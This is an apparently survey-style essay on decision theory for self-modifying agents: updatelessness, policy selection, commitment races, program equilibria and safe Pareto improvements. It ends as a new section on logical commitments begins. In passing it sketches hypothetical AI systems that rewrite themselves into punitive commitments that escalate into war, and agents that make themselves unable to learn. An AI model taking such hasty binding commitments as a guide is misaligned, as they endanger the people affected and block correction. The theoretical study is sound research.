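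The method helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has less computing time than the agent. The agent can work out exactly what the predictor put in the closed box, and if it does this before choosing a policy, it will take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so she leaves the closed box empty. But if the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to simulate the choice, it can see that a one-boxing policy will lead her to fill the box. The agent may even do slightly better than it would by always one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box whenever she expects one-boxing with a probability of at least 95 per cent, a policy of one-boxing 95.1 per cent of the time earns an average of $1,000,000 + 0.049 × $1,000 = $1,000,049.

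When asked how this differs from UDT2, the theory Ngo started from, Demski answered that policy selection has a precise definition and is only mostly updateless. The function f determines how updateless it is.

### Stopping too early or too late

If the early stage is too short, the market's prices are still chaotic and the agent may commit to a foolish policy. If the stage is too long, the agent learns things it would have done better to ignore, such as what is in the box. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing f. A slower-growing f solves more problems, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies. If f is the logarithm to base 2, the whole computation must run for about 10³⁰ steps before the early stage gets 100.

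Demski thinks no choice of f will help in a problem called Troll Bridge as long as f keeps growing. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying where it is. Like many learning systems, it occasionally tries a policy at random. If it crosses during one of these trials, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will eventually conclude that crossing is bad and settle for 5. He had not checked the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted that the argument works.

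In a comment on the post, Ngo asked why an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), shouldn't decide how to use the stage at f(n). In the example with a million steps, a stage of about 4 steps would then decide how to use the one with 20. Demski preferred to find a way to respect human intuitions about which information an agent should ignore. An agent may hand control to beings we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate with similar reasoners elsewhere in a multiverse if it ignores too little.

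Martín Soto, who has also worked on this problem, replied that extra stages give more protection against harmful information but also let the earliest stage make more silly decisions. He thinks no general solution is possible, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information or was lucky in its prior.

### A chooser that also learns

The early stage chooses a policy once, and the later stage follows it until the problem is over. Demski would have preferred a system that could keep thinking about which policy to use. Soto describes such a system, which he calls slow-learning policy selection, and thinks real agents resemble it. A small chooser recommends policies, and a larger, better-informed reasoner carries them out. The chooser also learns, but much more slowly, so it may recommend the same policy for a long time before switching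 to another.

A repeated form of counterfactual mugging shows what difference the speed makes. In a later essay, *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for each week you would have given up the $100. A fully updateless agent keeps paying forever, and an updateful one never pays.

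Suppose an agent learns in the tenth week of its life that the coin landed tails, and Omega asks for money that week and every week after. The table shows what happens with two slow choosers.

| Beliefs the chooser uses in week t | Last payment | Total paid after tails | Total received if heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those from week t/2 | Week 19 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Those from week log₂ t | Week 1,023 | $101,400 | $10,140,000 |

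Both choosers eventually accept that the coin landed tails, though the second takes about twenty years. Soto's variant therefore leaves the problem of choosing f, but a bad policy no longer has to last forever.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent may make a bad commitment because it assigned a possibility the wrong probability or never thought of it. *Open-minded updatelessness* is a rule for the second case. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out the prior it should have had if it had been aware of that possibility from the start, then follows the policy that is best under that prior.

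A game of Chicken illustrates this rule. The other driver perfectly predicts Alice's policy and moves first, and Alice sees his move before choosing hers. She gets 0 if she goes straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. At first she assumes that any such driver will respond sensibly to what he predicts. She therefore commits to going straight whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve.

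He goes straight anyway. It now occurs to Alice that some drivers might be "crazy" and go straight whatever they predict. Let p be the probability that she should have given to meeting such a driver, had she thought of it earlier. Her two policies were then worth:

Always go straight: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

Swerve if he goes straight: −1

Swerving is worth −1 because both kinds of driver go straight against an agent that swerves. If p is greater than one tenth, Alice drops her commitment and swerves. A closed-minded agent, which keeps judging its policy by its original prior, would crash.

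This differs from ordinary updating because what Alice sees can add a possibility to her list, but the weight she gives it comes from her prior. A sensible driver would have swerved, so Alice can now be certain that she is facing a crazy one. An updateful agent would swerve for that reason, but open-minded Alice ignores this evidence and uses her prior, p. If p is 0.05, always going straight was worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she keeps her commitment and goes straight even though she knows she will crash.

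The rule gives little guidance on how to find p. Some philosophers have suggested that an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between its old probabilities, but this doesn't determine how much probability to give the new one. Alice's decision depends only on whether that amount exceeds one tenth. One of the rule's originators, commenting on Demski's essay, said they had also meant the rule to cover revisions an agent makes when it finds better principles for setting its prior through philosophy.

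### Broad priors and Lizard World

Demski defends open-mindedness on the grounds that UDT may otherwise prevent an agent from learning. When people apply UDT to counterfactual mugging, they usually assume that the agent's prior matches the problem as described. But a real agent has to discover what problem it faces. It can't learn that it is in a world to which it gave no probability, so it needs a prior that covers many worlds, including some very strange ones.

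One of these might be Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward visitors whose policy is updateful. Suppose the prior gives Earth and Lizard World a probability of one half each, and the lizards pay $6,000 to anyone whose policy on Earth is to refuse Omega. (These figures are invented.) Then:

Paying Omega: 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475

Refusing: 0.5 × $6,000 = $3,000

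A UDT agent with this prior refuses Omega. It still refuses after decades on Earth without seeing a lizard, because its observations don't change the prior by which it judges policies. Making Lizard World very improbable helps only if there is a limit on what the lizards can offer. At a probability of one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion would still make the agent refuse.

UDT agents can still learn when the value of each world depends only on what the agent does in that world, as in the example of the AI choosing between puppies and rainbows. Suppose instead that each set of values also applies to what the AI makes in the other world. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while following the evidence is still worth 90. So the AI will make rainbows even after it learns that puppies are what matters.

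One reader replied that other strange worlds might reward the opposite behaviour and cancel the lizards out. Demski admitted he had overstated the danger, but he didn't expect everything to cancel. He thought that, with a broad prior, worlds we would call delusional would still often influence a UDT agent more than its knowledge of its own world did.

### The learning-UDT condition

Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be what P₀ would become if the agent updated it on each new piece of information. Demski defines *learning-UDT* as follows:

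For every n, there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.

The condition includes P₀, so the agent must eventually do what UDT recommends under the original prior and under every updated version of it. This is possible only if all these recommendations eventually agree. In the Lizard World example they never do, because UDT always recommends refusing Omega under P₀, but recommends paying whenever Omega tosses a new coin under a prior updated on enough evidence of being on Earth.

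An agent could avoid such conflicts if its prior limited how much one world can depend on behaviour in another. Nobody has shown that such a prior can still be rich enough for the agent to learn about problems like counterfactual mugging, and Demski leaves the question open. The alternative is to change the decision rule, so that at time t the agent applies UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f grows without limit. Demski calls this *eventual learning*. The two slow choosers in the table above both satisfy it, and both give up UDT with the original prior. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires eventual learning, only that an agent using UDT can fail to learn in a way that seems bad.

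He also sketches a compromise that treats the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will visit five times, always using the same coin. The ordinary calculation favours saying yes every time, because that gives the highest average wealth. Nash bargaining, a standard model of how two parties reach agreement, instead maximises the product of what the two sides end up with, assuming each would have nothing without a deal.

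| Times you say yes | Final wealth if heads | Final wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best agreement is to pay twice. Demski says this needs much more work. The agent in the tails branch gains nothing from paying Omega, so it would have no reason to agree unless the payments were part of a larger bargain.

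### Good priors or a different rule

Wei Dai wasn't convinced that the problem was specific to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian agent might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Dai asked why good priors wouldn't solve both problems, since they would presumably give such gods a low probability. He saw choosing a prior as a task more for philosophy than for learning, and had no objection to paying Omega every week.

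Demski agreed that the apple case is a problem for everyone, but argued that updateful agents have more ways to deal with hypotheses of this kind. Evidence can count against them, and designers can correct the agent's estimates with feedback. Neither reduces the influence of Lizard World on a UDT agent, because only the prior probability matters. His reply is persuasive for worlds that evidence can rule out, but neither kind of agent can rule out a god who leaves no evidence until after death.

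Demski also argues that people don't know their own priors. Suppose the designers of a superintelligent AI that runs UDT had narrowed the prior they wanted to two candidates. An even mixture of the two would lead to catastrophe, but the AI could find out which one they meant. They would clearly want it to do so and act on the answer. He thinks people are in much the same position when they decide which beliefs to endorse, so they shouldn't bind themselves completely to the first ones they can write down.

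*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a later post on the same forum, goes further, arguing that sufficiently mistaken priors can leave any agent permanently stupid and that UDT makes this much more likely. An agent that honours commitments it would have made before it existed defers to a self that knew nothing about the universe. If it also keeps its early beliefs about mathematics, one early error may lead it to follow a bad strategy for ever, and the author says he wouldn't build a robot that way.

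He prefers what LessWrong calls Son-of-EDT, the successor that an EDT agent would build using everything it currently knows. This successor should do well on problems like Newcomb's if the original agent anticipated them. But an agent that can rewrite itself as soon as it exists will choose its successor when it knows almost nothing, so the successor would inherit many of UDT's problems. He suggests that the agent should not have the means to rewrite itself until it has matured, unless someone can safely undo the changes and restart it.

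### Undoing changes that did not pay

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an agent that can undo changes to its own policy. Before each change, the agent saves the affected parts of the policy on a stack, with the newest entry on top, and records the time and its total reward so far. At intervals, it checks whether reward has come in faster since the latest change than since the change before it. If not, the agent restores the old policy, removes the entry and checks the next one down.

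Suppose an agent makes change A at time 100, when its total reward is 10, and change B at time 200, when its total is 30. At time 300 the total is 45.

| Period up to time 300 | Reward | Length | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 45 | 300 | 0.150 |
| Since change A | 35 | 200 | 0.175 |
| Since change B | 15 | 100 | 0.150 |

The average reward rate since B is lower than the rate since A, so the agent undoes B. The rate since A is higher than the rate over the agent's whole life, so it keeps A until the next check. The average rate from each surviving change to the present is always higher than the rate from the surviving change before it. Time spent thinking counts too, so a change that makes the agent deliberate for too long may not survive.

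Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this on a 23-by-23 maze. The agent had to find four goals, then five, six and seven, and it went through each set ten times. It searched for short programs that would lead it to a goal, and whenever one worked, it made that program's instructions more likely in future searches. When the agent carried what it had learned from one set of goals to the next, it needed 1,820,000 steps in total. With the success-story algorithm added, it needed 873,000. At the end, 63 changes to its policy were still in force, compared with 996 without the algorithm.

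Much of the benefit came from abandoning habits that had worked earlier. After the agent found the fifth goal, its policy was too closely fitted to the easiest route there. When no further reward came for a long time, the algorithm undid some of the changes, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner. The totals are for each version's best learning rate. The version with the algorithm completed every task at every rate tried, while the version without it failed on many goals at high rates.

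Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, presents the method as suitable for an agent that can rewrite its own policy, including how it learns. However, the algorithm counts only the reward the agent actually receives, so it is biased towards commitments that earn reward in the agent's own history over those that earn it in branches that did not happen. If Omega visits once and the coin lands tails, a commitment to pay will look like a pure loss, and the agent will undo it if it checks soon afterwards. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the same commitment brings in $4,950 a week on average and will probably survive.

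### Promising a probability

A company that promises to deliver goods may later learn that another customer would pay more. Zhang, Durfee and colleagues (2016), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty*, ask how far an agent in this position can change its plans while still keeping its word. In their model, a robot promises a user that some condition φ will hold at time τ with a probability of at least ρ. The robot must follow a policy π for which

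Pr(φ holds at time τ | π, s₀) ≥ ρ,

where s₀ is the state in which the robot started.

The robot's promise covers its behaviour, but the outcome may still depend on luck. If it promises to open a gate with probability 0.7 and tries a switch that works 70 per cent of the time, it has kept its promise even if the switch fails. Zhang and colleagues considered requiring the robot to meet the same probability again from its new situation, but rejected this because bad luck may have made that impossible.

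As the robot learns more about its rewards, it may switch to any policy that satisfies the inequality from the start and agrees with what it has done so far. Zhang and colleagues compare this method, CCIMR, with two others. One plans in advance for everything the robot might learn, which gives the best results but soon takes too much computation. The other fixes a policy at the start. They argue that with CCIMR the robot always keeps its promise and that its expected reward falls between those of the other two methods.

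In one test, a simulated Mars rover examined rocks on a grid. It was committed to leaving the area with a probability that rose as the deadline approached. Planning for every possibility was almost unusable even on a tiny grid. The table compares the other two methods.

| Size of problem | Reward with a fixed policy | Reward with CCIMR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, 7 rocks, 14 steps | 7.50 | 15.41 |
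| 5 × 5 grid, 7 rocks, 25 steps | 15.00 | 44.83 |
| 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks, 14 steps | 10.50 | 20.74 |
| 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks, 49 steps | 28.00 | 53.58 |

On the largest problem, CCIMR took 55 seconds and the fixed policy 8.

The proof that CCIMR meets its commitments is only a sketch, and it seems to need the further condition that what the robot learns about its rewards does not depend on where chance takes it. Suppose a robot has promised to help with a probability of 0.5, and chance sends it down a left or a right corridor with equal probability. In the left corridor, it learns that helping there would greatly reduce its reward, so it adopts the policy "help only in the right corridor". In the right corridor, it learns that helping there would greatly reduce its reward, so it adopts the policy "help only in the left corridor". Each policy meets the promise when judged from the start, but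 the robot never helps anyone. An agent that is allowed to revise its policy could in this way shift its obligations into branches that it already knows did not happen.

### What a predictor can still rely on

The main objection to all these methods is that a commitment influences other people only if they expect the agent to keep it. In Alice's game of Chicken, a sensible opponent who predicts that she will revise her policy has good reason to go straight. She then thinks of crazy drivers, concludes that she should have allowed for them, and swerves. If he had known she was closed-minded, he would have swerved.

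| Alice's policy | Against a sensible driver | Against a crazy driver | Average if 20 per cent are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revises | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Revises and swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Proponents of open-mindedness accept this drawback. They point out that Alice would have chosen to swerve if she had been aware of crazy drivers from the start, and sensible drivers would have taken advantage of that too. Being open to revision hurts her on average only if she overestimates how common crazy drivers are. They also considered allowing only revisions that nobody can exploit, but in this game that rule would stop Alice from revising at all. No rule can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by the revised prior.

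A critic answered that other agents can deliberately influence the revision. Someone might make a threat that Alice had never imagined, expecting her to add it to her prior and give in. If enough agents do this, they will again be racing to commit first.

Keeping a promise separate from the rest of the policy avoids some of these difficulties. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the user needs to know only what the robot has promised, by when and with what probability, so the robot can revise everything else without disappointing anyone. This works less well in Chicken, where the other driver relies on the part of the policy that Alice wants to revise.

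Slow learning can also be enough if the predictor cares only about the near future. The driver in the desert wants his money when you reach town, so a chooser that takes a month to revise the commitment is as good for him as one that never does. Omega's weekly visits are a harder case, because the agent loses the benefit of every visit after its chooser revises the commitment.

An agent that foresees this loss might try to stop itself from learning. Under its prior, each further week of paying is worth $4,950 before the toss, so it has a reason to make itself fully updateless. Demski attributes this objection to an imaginary critic. He replies that nobody has proved that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged either. An agent with a broad prior might recognise, as its designers can, that the prior contains a lot of nonsense, and prefer a successor that learns.

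One commenter on Demski's essay insisted that an agent making a single decision must either use or ignore a piece of information, and gives something up either way. Demski agreed, but said that an agent facing a series of decisions can pay Omega on some visits and refuse on others, as in the bargain where it pays on two visits out of five and still has $300 if the coin lands tails.

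## Committing before others do, or learning about them first

An agent that deals with others has to decide when to commit as well as what to commit to. If it waits, it can learn about the others and avoid a foolish commitment, but they may commit first. An agent that follows UDT chooses its policy before it learns anything. An updateful agent will commit early only when others have yet to respond to it, and an open-minded agent can commit early and revise later. Ngo's agent can freeze a subagent at any point, so it has to decide when to make each commitment.

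### Why haste pays

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described the danger of commitment races in a forum post. He considers agents that choose acts only for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in. It will also give in to any credible threat, because once the threat has been made, resisting would only make things worse. When two of these agents meet, the one that committed first can dictate terms.

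Which agent commits first depends on how much each knew about the other when it committed, not on the time at which it did so. If Ann locks her steering wheel on Monday and Ben locks his on Friday without having heard about hers, neither was first and they will crash. Ben can also end up second just by thinking. Once he has worked out that Ann will probably lock her wheel, he will respond to that prediction and swerve.

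All the agents would be better off if they took time to learn before committing, but each gains by committing slightly earlier than the rest. They therefore commit when they know less than they should. Becoming updateless is an extreme case because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

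In his main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later the two systems meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

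In a made-up case, A and B must divide 100 units of a resource, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. A wants as much as possible, while B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of each side's maximum. If A has adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B the Nash rule, A will demand 67 and B will punish any demand above 50. If they had adopted the opposite rules, A would ask for 50 and B for 33, and their demands would be compatible. When they committed, neither knew anything about the other, so neither could check whether their rules would conflict.

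Kokotajlo does not claim that such wars are the likely outcome, only that the risk deserves much more thought.

### When it pays to commit blind

In Ann and Ben's game of Chicken, suppose that drivers who have not committed always swerve, and let p be the probability that Ben has already committed to going straight. If Ann commits to going straight without looking, her expected payoff is 1 − 11p. If she looks first, she remains uncommitted and swerves, so her expected payoff is −p. Committing without looking is therefore better only when p is below 0.1.

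Suppose drivers in a large population meet at random, and a share p of them are committed. The average payoff over all drivers is then −10p².

| Share committed (p) | Commit blind | Look first | Average over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −10 | −1 | −10 |

The first drivers to commit do well, so others copy them and p rises. Once p reaches one tenth, committing no longer gives an advantage. Every driver then has an expected payoff of −0.1, whether committed or not, but would have had 0 if nobody had committed.

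Commitment stops spreading at that point only if drivers can see how common it has become. But a driver in a hurry to commit avoids learning anything about other drivers, including this. If they all guess that p is 0.05, each expects a payoff of 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so they all commit and every meeting ends in a crash.

The calculation also assumes that a driver who looks first has no time left to commit. If Ann could look and then lock her wheel if Ben had not committed, she would expect (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is never worse than committing blind. So Ann's reason to hurry is the fear that looking takes too long, or that Ben will recognise her as a driver who looks and will lock his own wheel. The threshold in the original calculation also depends on how bad a crash is. If a crash were worth −1,000 instead of −10, committing blind would be better than looking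 first only when p was below one in a thousand.

Finally, the result depends on uncommitted drivers always giving way. If they go straight against a committed driver with probability s, the first driver to commit has an expected payoff of 1 − 11s, which is negative when s is above one eleventh.

### Refusing to reward the first mover

Yudkowsky's answer to Kokotajlo relies on such refusals. In his view, only agents that respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent get caught in commitment races. In an Ultimatum Game with $10 to divide, he regards $5 each as fair. If someone demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. At a probability of 0.82, for instance, the demand is worth 0.82 × $6 = $4.92 on average, so the other player would have done better to ask for $5, however early they committed to demanding $6.

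Under the same rule, B would accept A's demand for 67 units a little less than three quarters of the time, so A and B would fight in just over a quarter of cases instead of all of them.

Refusing is costly, however. Against a demand for $6, Yudkowsky's rule gives him an average of 0.82 × $4 = $3.28, when he could have had $4 by always agreeing. He recovers the difference only if the rule deters people from making such demands. One commenter objected that some opponents will not be deterred. Yudkowsky bound himself to a fair demand because an agent known to compromise loses bargaining power, and these opponents may have bound themselves to an unfair one for the same reason.

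Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's handling of one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he did not know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

### Whether information can hurt

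*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that agents cannot avoid some trade-off between strategic advantage and the use of information. In Chicken, a driver known to wait and respond lets the other driver decide the outcome, as Ben did when he could see Ann's move. Always going straight prevents this, but leads to a crash with anyone who has already committed to doing the same.

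Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't solve the problem. If that decision depends on all the information, others can exploit it just as before, and otherwise the agent is ignoring information after all. Not watching other agents isn't enough either, because an agent can learn something about what they will do just by thinking about the incentives in a game. He doesn't present this as a proof of impossibility, and he thinks agents might discover that some kinds of information are usually safe to learn.

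Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant. An updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so learning something cannot make it abandon its plan. He made an exception for perverse agents that punish others for what they know, but he thought they would lose by doing so.

Soto accepted that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. With her wheel locked, Ann can safely watch Ben as closely as she wants. The trade-off is over whether her action should depend on what she sees, which she must decide using her prior. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and their decisions may be incompatible.

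Even agents with the same prior can collide. Suppose Ann and Ben are both updateless, and each believes nine drivers in ten will predict their policy and give way to someone who never swerves, while the tenth has already committed to going straight. Never swerving is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. Doing the opposite of whatever the other driver does is worth −1, because both kinds of driver will go straight against that policy. Both therefore adopt the policy of never swerving, and they crash. Information did not harm either of them, which is Yudkowsky's point, but being updateless did not help them coordinate.

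The agents would do better if each were certain that the other reasoned exactly as it does. If both commit with probability q, each gets −10q² on average, so the best choice is never to commit. In a related discussion, one participant doubted that agents with a lot at stake would have such closely linked reasoning. An agent that expects the other to concede has an incentive to make its own reasoning different.

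Greater intelligence may not be enough to solve this. Soto points out that making a Go program cleverer helps it beat humans but not copies of itself. More capable agents are better at finding ways to cooperate, but also at tricking one another to get a larger share.

### Later and narrower commitments

In Ngo's thread, the reader who defended UDT2 thought that limited computing power would restrain the race. An agent has to be able to work out its own policy, and other agents have to be able to predict it, or the commitment won't influence them. Agents can do neither with a policy that covers every conceivable situation and is chosen in near-total ignorance. This pushes them to decide with only modestly less knowledge than they have now, and to cover only the middle-term future. The reader thought that UDT 1.1 could not find this balance but that something like UDT2 might.

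The argument favours Ngo's model over a single choice at the start, because an agent that adds commitments one by one can make each narrow and well informed. It gives less protection against crude commitments such as "never swerve", which takes almost no computing power and which anyone can anticipate.

Kokotajlo suggests starting with a small commitment that still lets the agent learn most things. The agent keeps studying the world and the theory of cooperation, but puts off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it has found a good way to bargain. This works only if the agent can tell in advance which thoughts would weaken its position. Another proposal is for agents to update on what they compute but not on what they observe.

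### Programs that read each other

Ann's lock commits her to going straight whatever Ben does. A conditional commitment depends on what others have committed to, like a shop's promise to match any price its competitors advertise.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing acts. Each program reads the other and then acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. They get $2 each. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Tennenholtz showed that any individually rational outcome of independently randomised play can be an equilibrium, even in a game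 played once. An outcome is individually rational if each player gets at least the amount that the other player cannot stop her from getting.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile, because one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each seems to need the other to go first.

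Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) go further than Tennenholtz in *A commitment folk theorem*. They prove that every two-player game has a set of commitment devices that can produce, in equilibrium, any individually rational payoffs the players could reach together, including by a shared lottery. The devices are voluntary, so a player can always play the original game without committing. Each device must respond to the other device, not to the action it chooses. This rule excludes contradictions such as two shops that each promise to charge $50 less than the other.

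One of their examples shows why the shared lottery matters. Each player can fight or relinquish. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight with the same probability, independently of each other, each can average at most about 3.1. A lottery that decides who relinquishes gives them 5 each on average.

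### Too many equilibria

These theorems show which outcomes rational players could sustain, but not which one they will reach. By the commitment folk theorem, Ann and Ben could sustain a win for Ann, a win for Ben, or both swerving. They could even sustain a lottery that makes them crash one time in ten, which gives each of them −1.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that whenever a pair of definite acts is an equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always perform those acts are an equilibrium too. Two programs that always defect ignore each other's code, so neither player gains by changing her own program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is a modest problem, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and can aim for it. In experiments with that game, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more in equilibrium when they had more information about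 each other. A simulation in which successful programs spread also produced more cooperation. Chicken is harder because each driver prefers a different equilibrium.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how conflict can return when players choose their programs. Suppose two people each have an AI assistant arrange a meeting between them. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, neither person gets anything.

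The first person could submit "always slot 1". Or she could submit a program that gives way by choosing slot 2 if the other program is "always slot 2", and chooses slot 1 otherwise. Suppose she thinks the second person will submit the corresponding program that gives way with probability y, and "always slot 2" with probability 1 − y. Then:

Always slot 1: 3y

Willing to give way: 1 − y

Two programs that would give way to a fixed demand each start with their owner's favourite slot, so there is no meeting. She therefore insists on slot 1 whenever y is above one quarter. If he reasons the same way, both insist and again there is no meeting. Their programs could read each other perfectly, but she and he each had to choose a program without knowing which one the other would submit.

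*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional commitments of this kind require agents to reveal their strategies or source code to each other, which may also be impractical.

### Improving the outcome without choosing it

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around the disagreement, called a *safe Pareto improvement*. This is a commitment that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been in the original game, however that game would have turned out, and can leave someone better off. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory can tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

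In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) construct such an improvement for a version of Chicken. The second player has an extra act, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and her nothing. She would never concede by choice, because swerving always gives her more. But the players can agree to use this act. Each secretly writes "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit in advance to what they will do, and what they will pay, under each combination.

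| First player writes | Second player writes | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Straight | Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first player writes "straight", the second player concedes and the first pays her 3, so the first ends up with 8 − 3 = 5 and the second with 0 + 3 = 3. If both write "straight", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

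Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are the same as before. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each chooses "straight" one time in six in both versions, but their average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8, so they benefit without having to agree on who would have won.

The improvement is guaranteed only if people play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption for games in which no player has a clearly inferior act to remove. But actual players might become bolder once the penalty for a crash is 2 instead of 9.

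If the assumption holds, an agent can safely make this kind of commitment before it learns how the other will bargain, because it won't be worse off in any case. But either player could still bind herself to write "straight", and if both did, each would get −2, the worst result the agreement allows.

Ann and Ben's version of Chicken has no unused act like conceding. Payments between them can't help either, because every outcome except a crash has the same total value. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an outside bettor. Ann and Ben commit to swerving whatever they write, and to making payments that reproduce the payoffs of the original game. If both write "straight", each pays the bettor 10, the amount each would lose in a crash. They sell the bettor the right to these payments beforehand.

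If each agent writes "straight" one time in ten, the right is worth 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. A bettor who pays that much gives each agent 0.1, which raises their average from −0.1 to 0. The scheme requires something like money that the agents can transfer without loss. They must also not make other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making the bad outcome more likely.

Players often have several safe improvements to choose from and may prefer different ones, so part of the original disagreement returns. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. When players used agreements like the one above, allowing payments made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

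DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each player submits a program with a default demand and a rule for renegotiating if the demands clash. The programs then compare the outcomes each would accept instead and choose one that both would accept, if there is one. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well by being willing to accept an outcome that gives both players their lowest payoffs from any efficient outcome as by refusing it. If both are willing, each is guaranteed at least that payoff.

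In the scheduling game, this guarantees each of them 1, which they can get by meeting in slot 3. In Ann and Ben's game, it guarantees −1 each, where two clashing demands would give them −10. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that when the players' interests partly conflict, these methods cannot guarantee more. They assume that the programs can read each other exactly and that neither player expects the other to punish her for being willing to renegotiate. If an opponent took that willingness as weakness and raised his demands, the guarantee would fail.

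*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a special case that one side can set up on its own. An owner builds an AI agent that cares as much about preventing some act Z as about preventing Y, the act people would normally threaten. If Z does the owner little harm and the threatener switches to threatening Z, carrying out the threat does less damage. The threatener loses nothing by this, whereas he would lose if the agent committed to never giving in. The owner also doesn't need to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. But the threatener must believe that the agent cares about Z, or he will keep threatening Y.

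## Commitments about mathematical facts, and subagents that do not know them

Ben can learn that Ann will lock her steering wheel either by watching her or by working it out. If he has committed only to ignoring what he sees, he could still deduce that she will lock it and swerve. An agent that makes commitments therefore has to decide whether they should also hold regardless of facts it could compute.

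### A digit of pi in place of the coin

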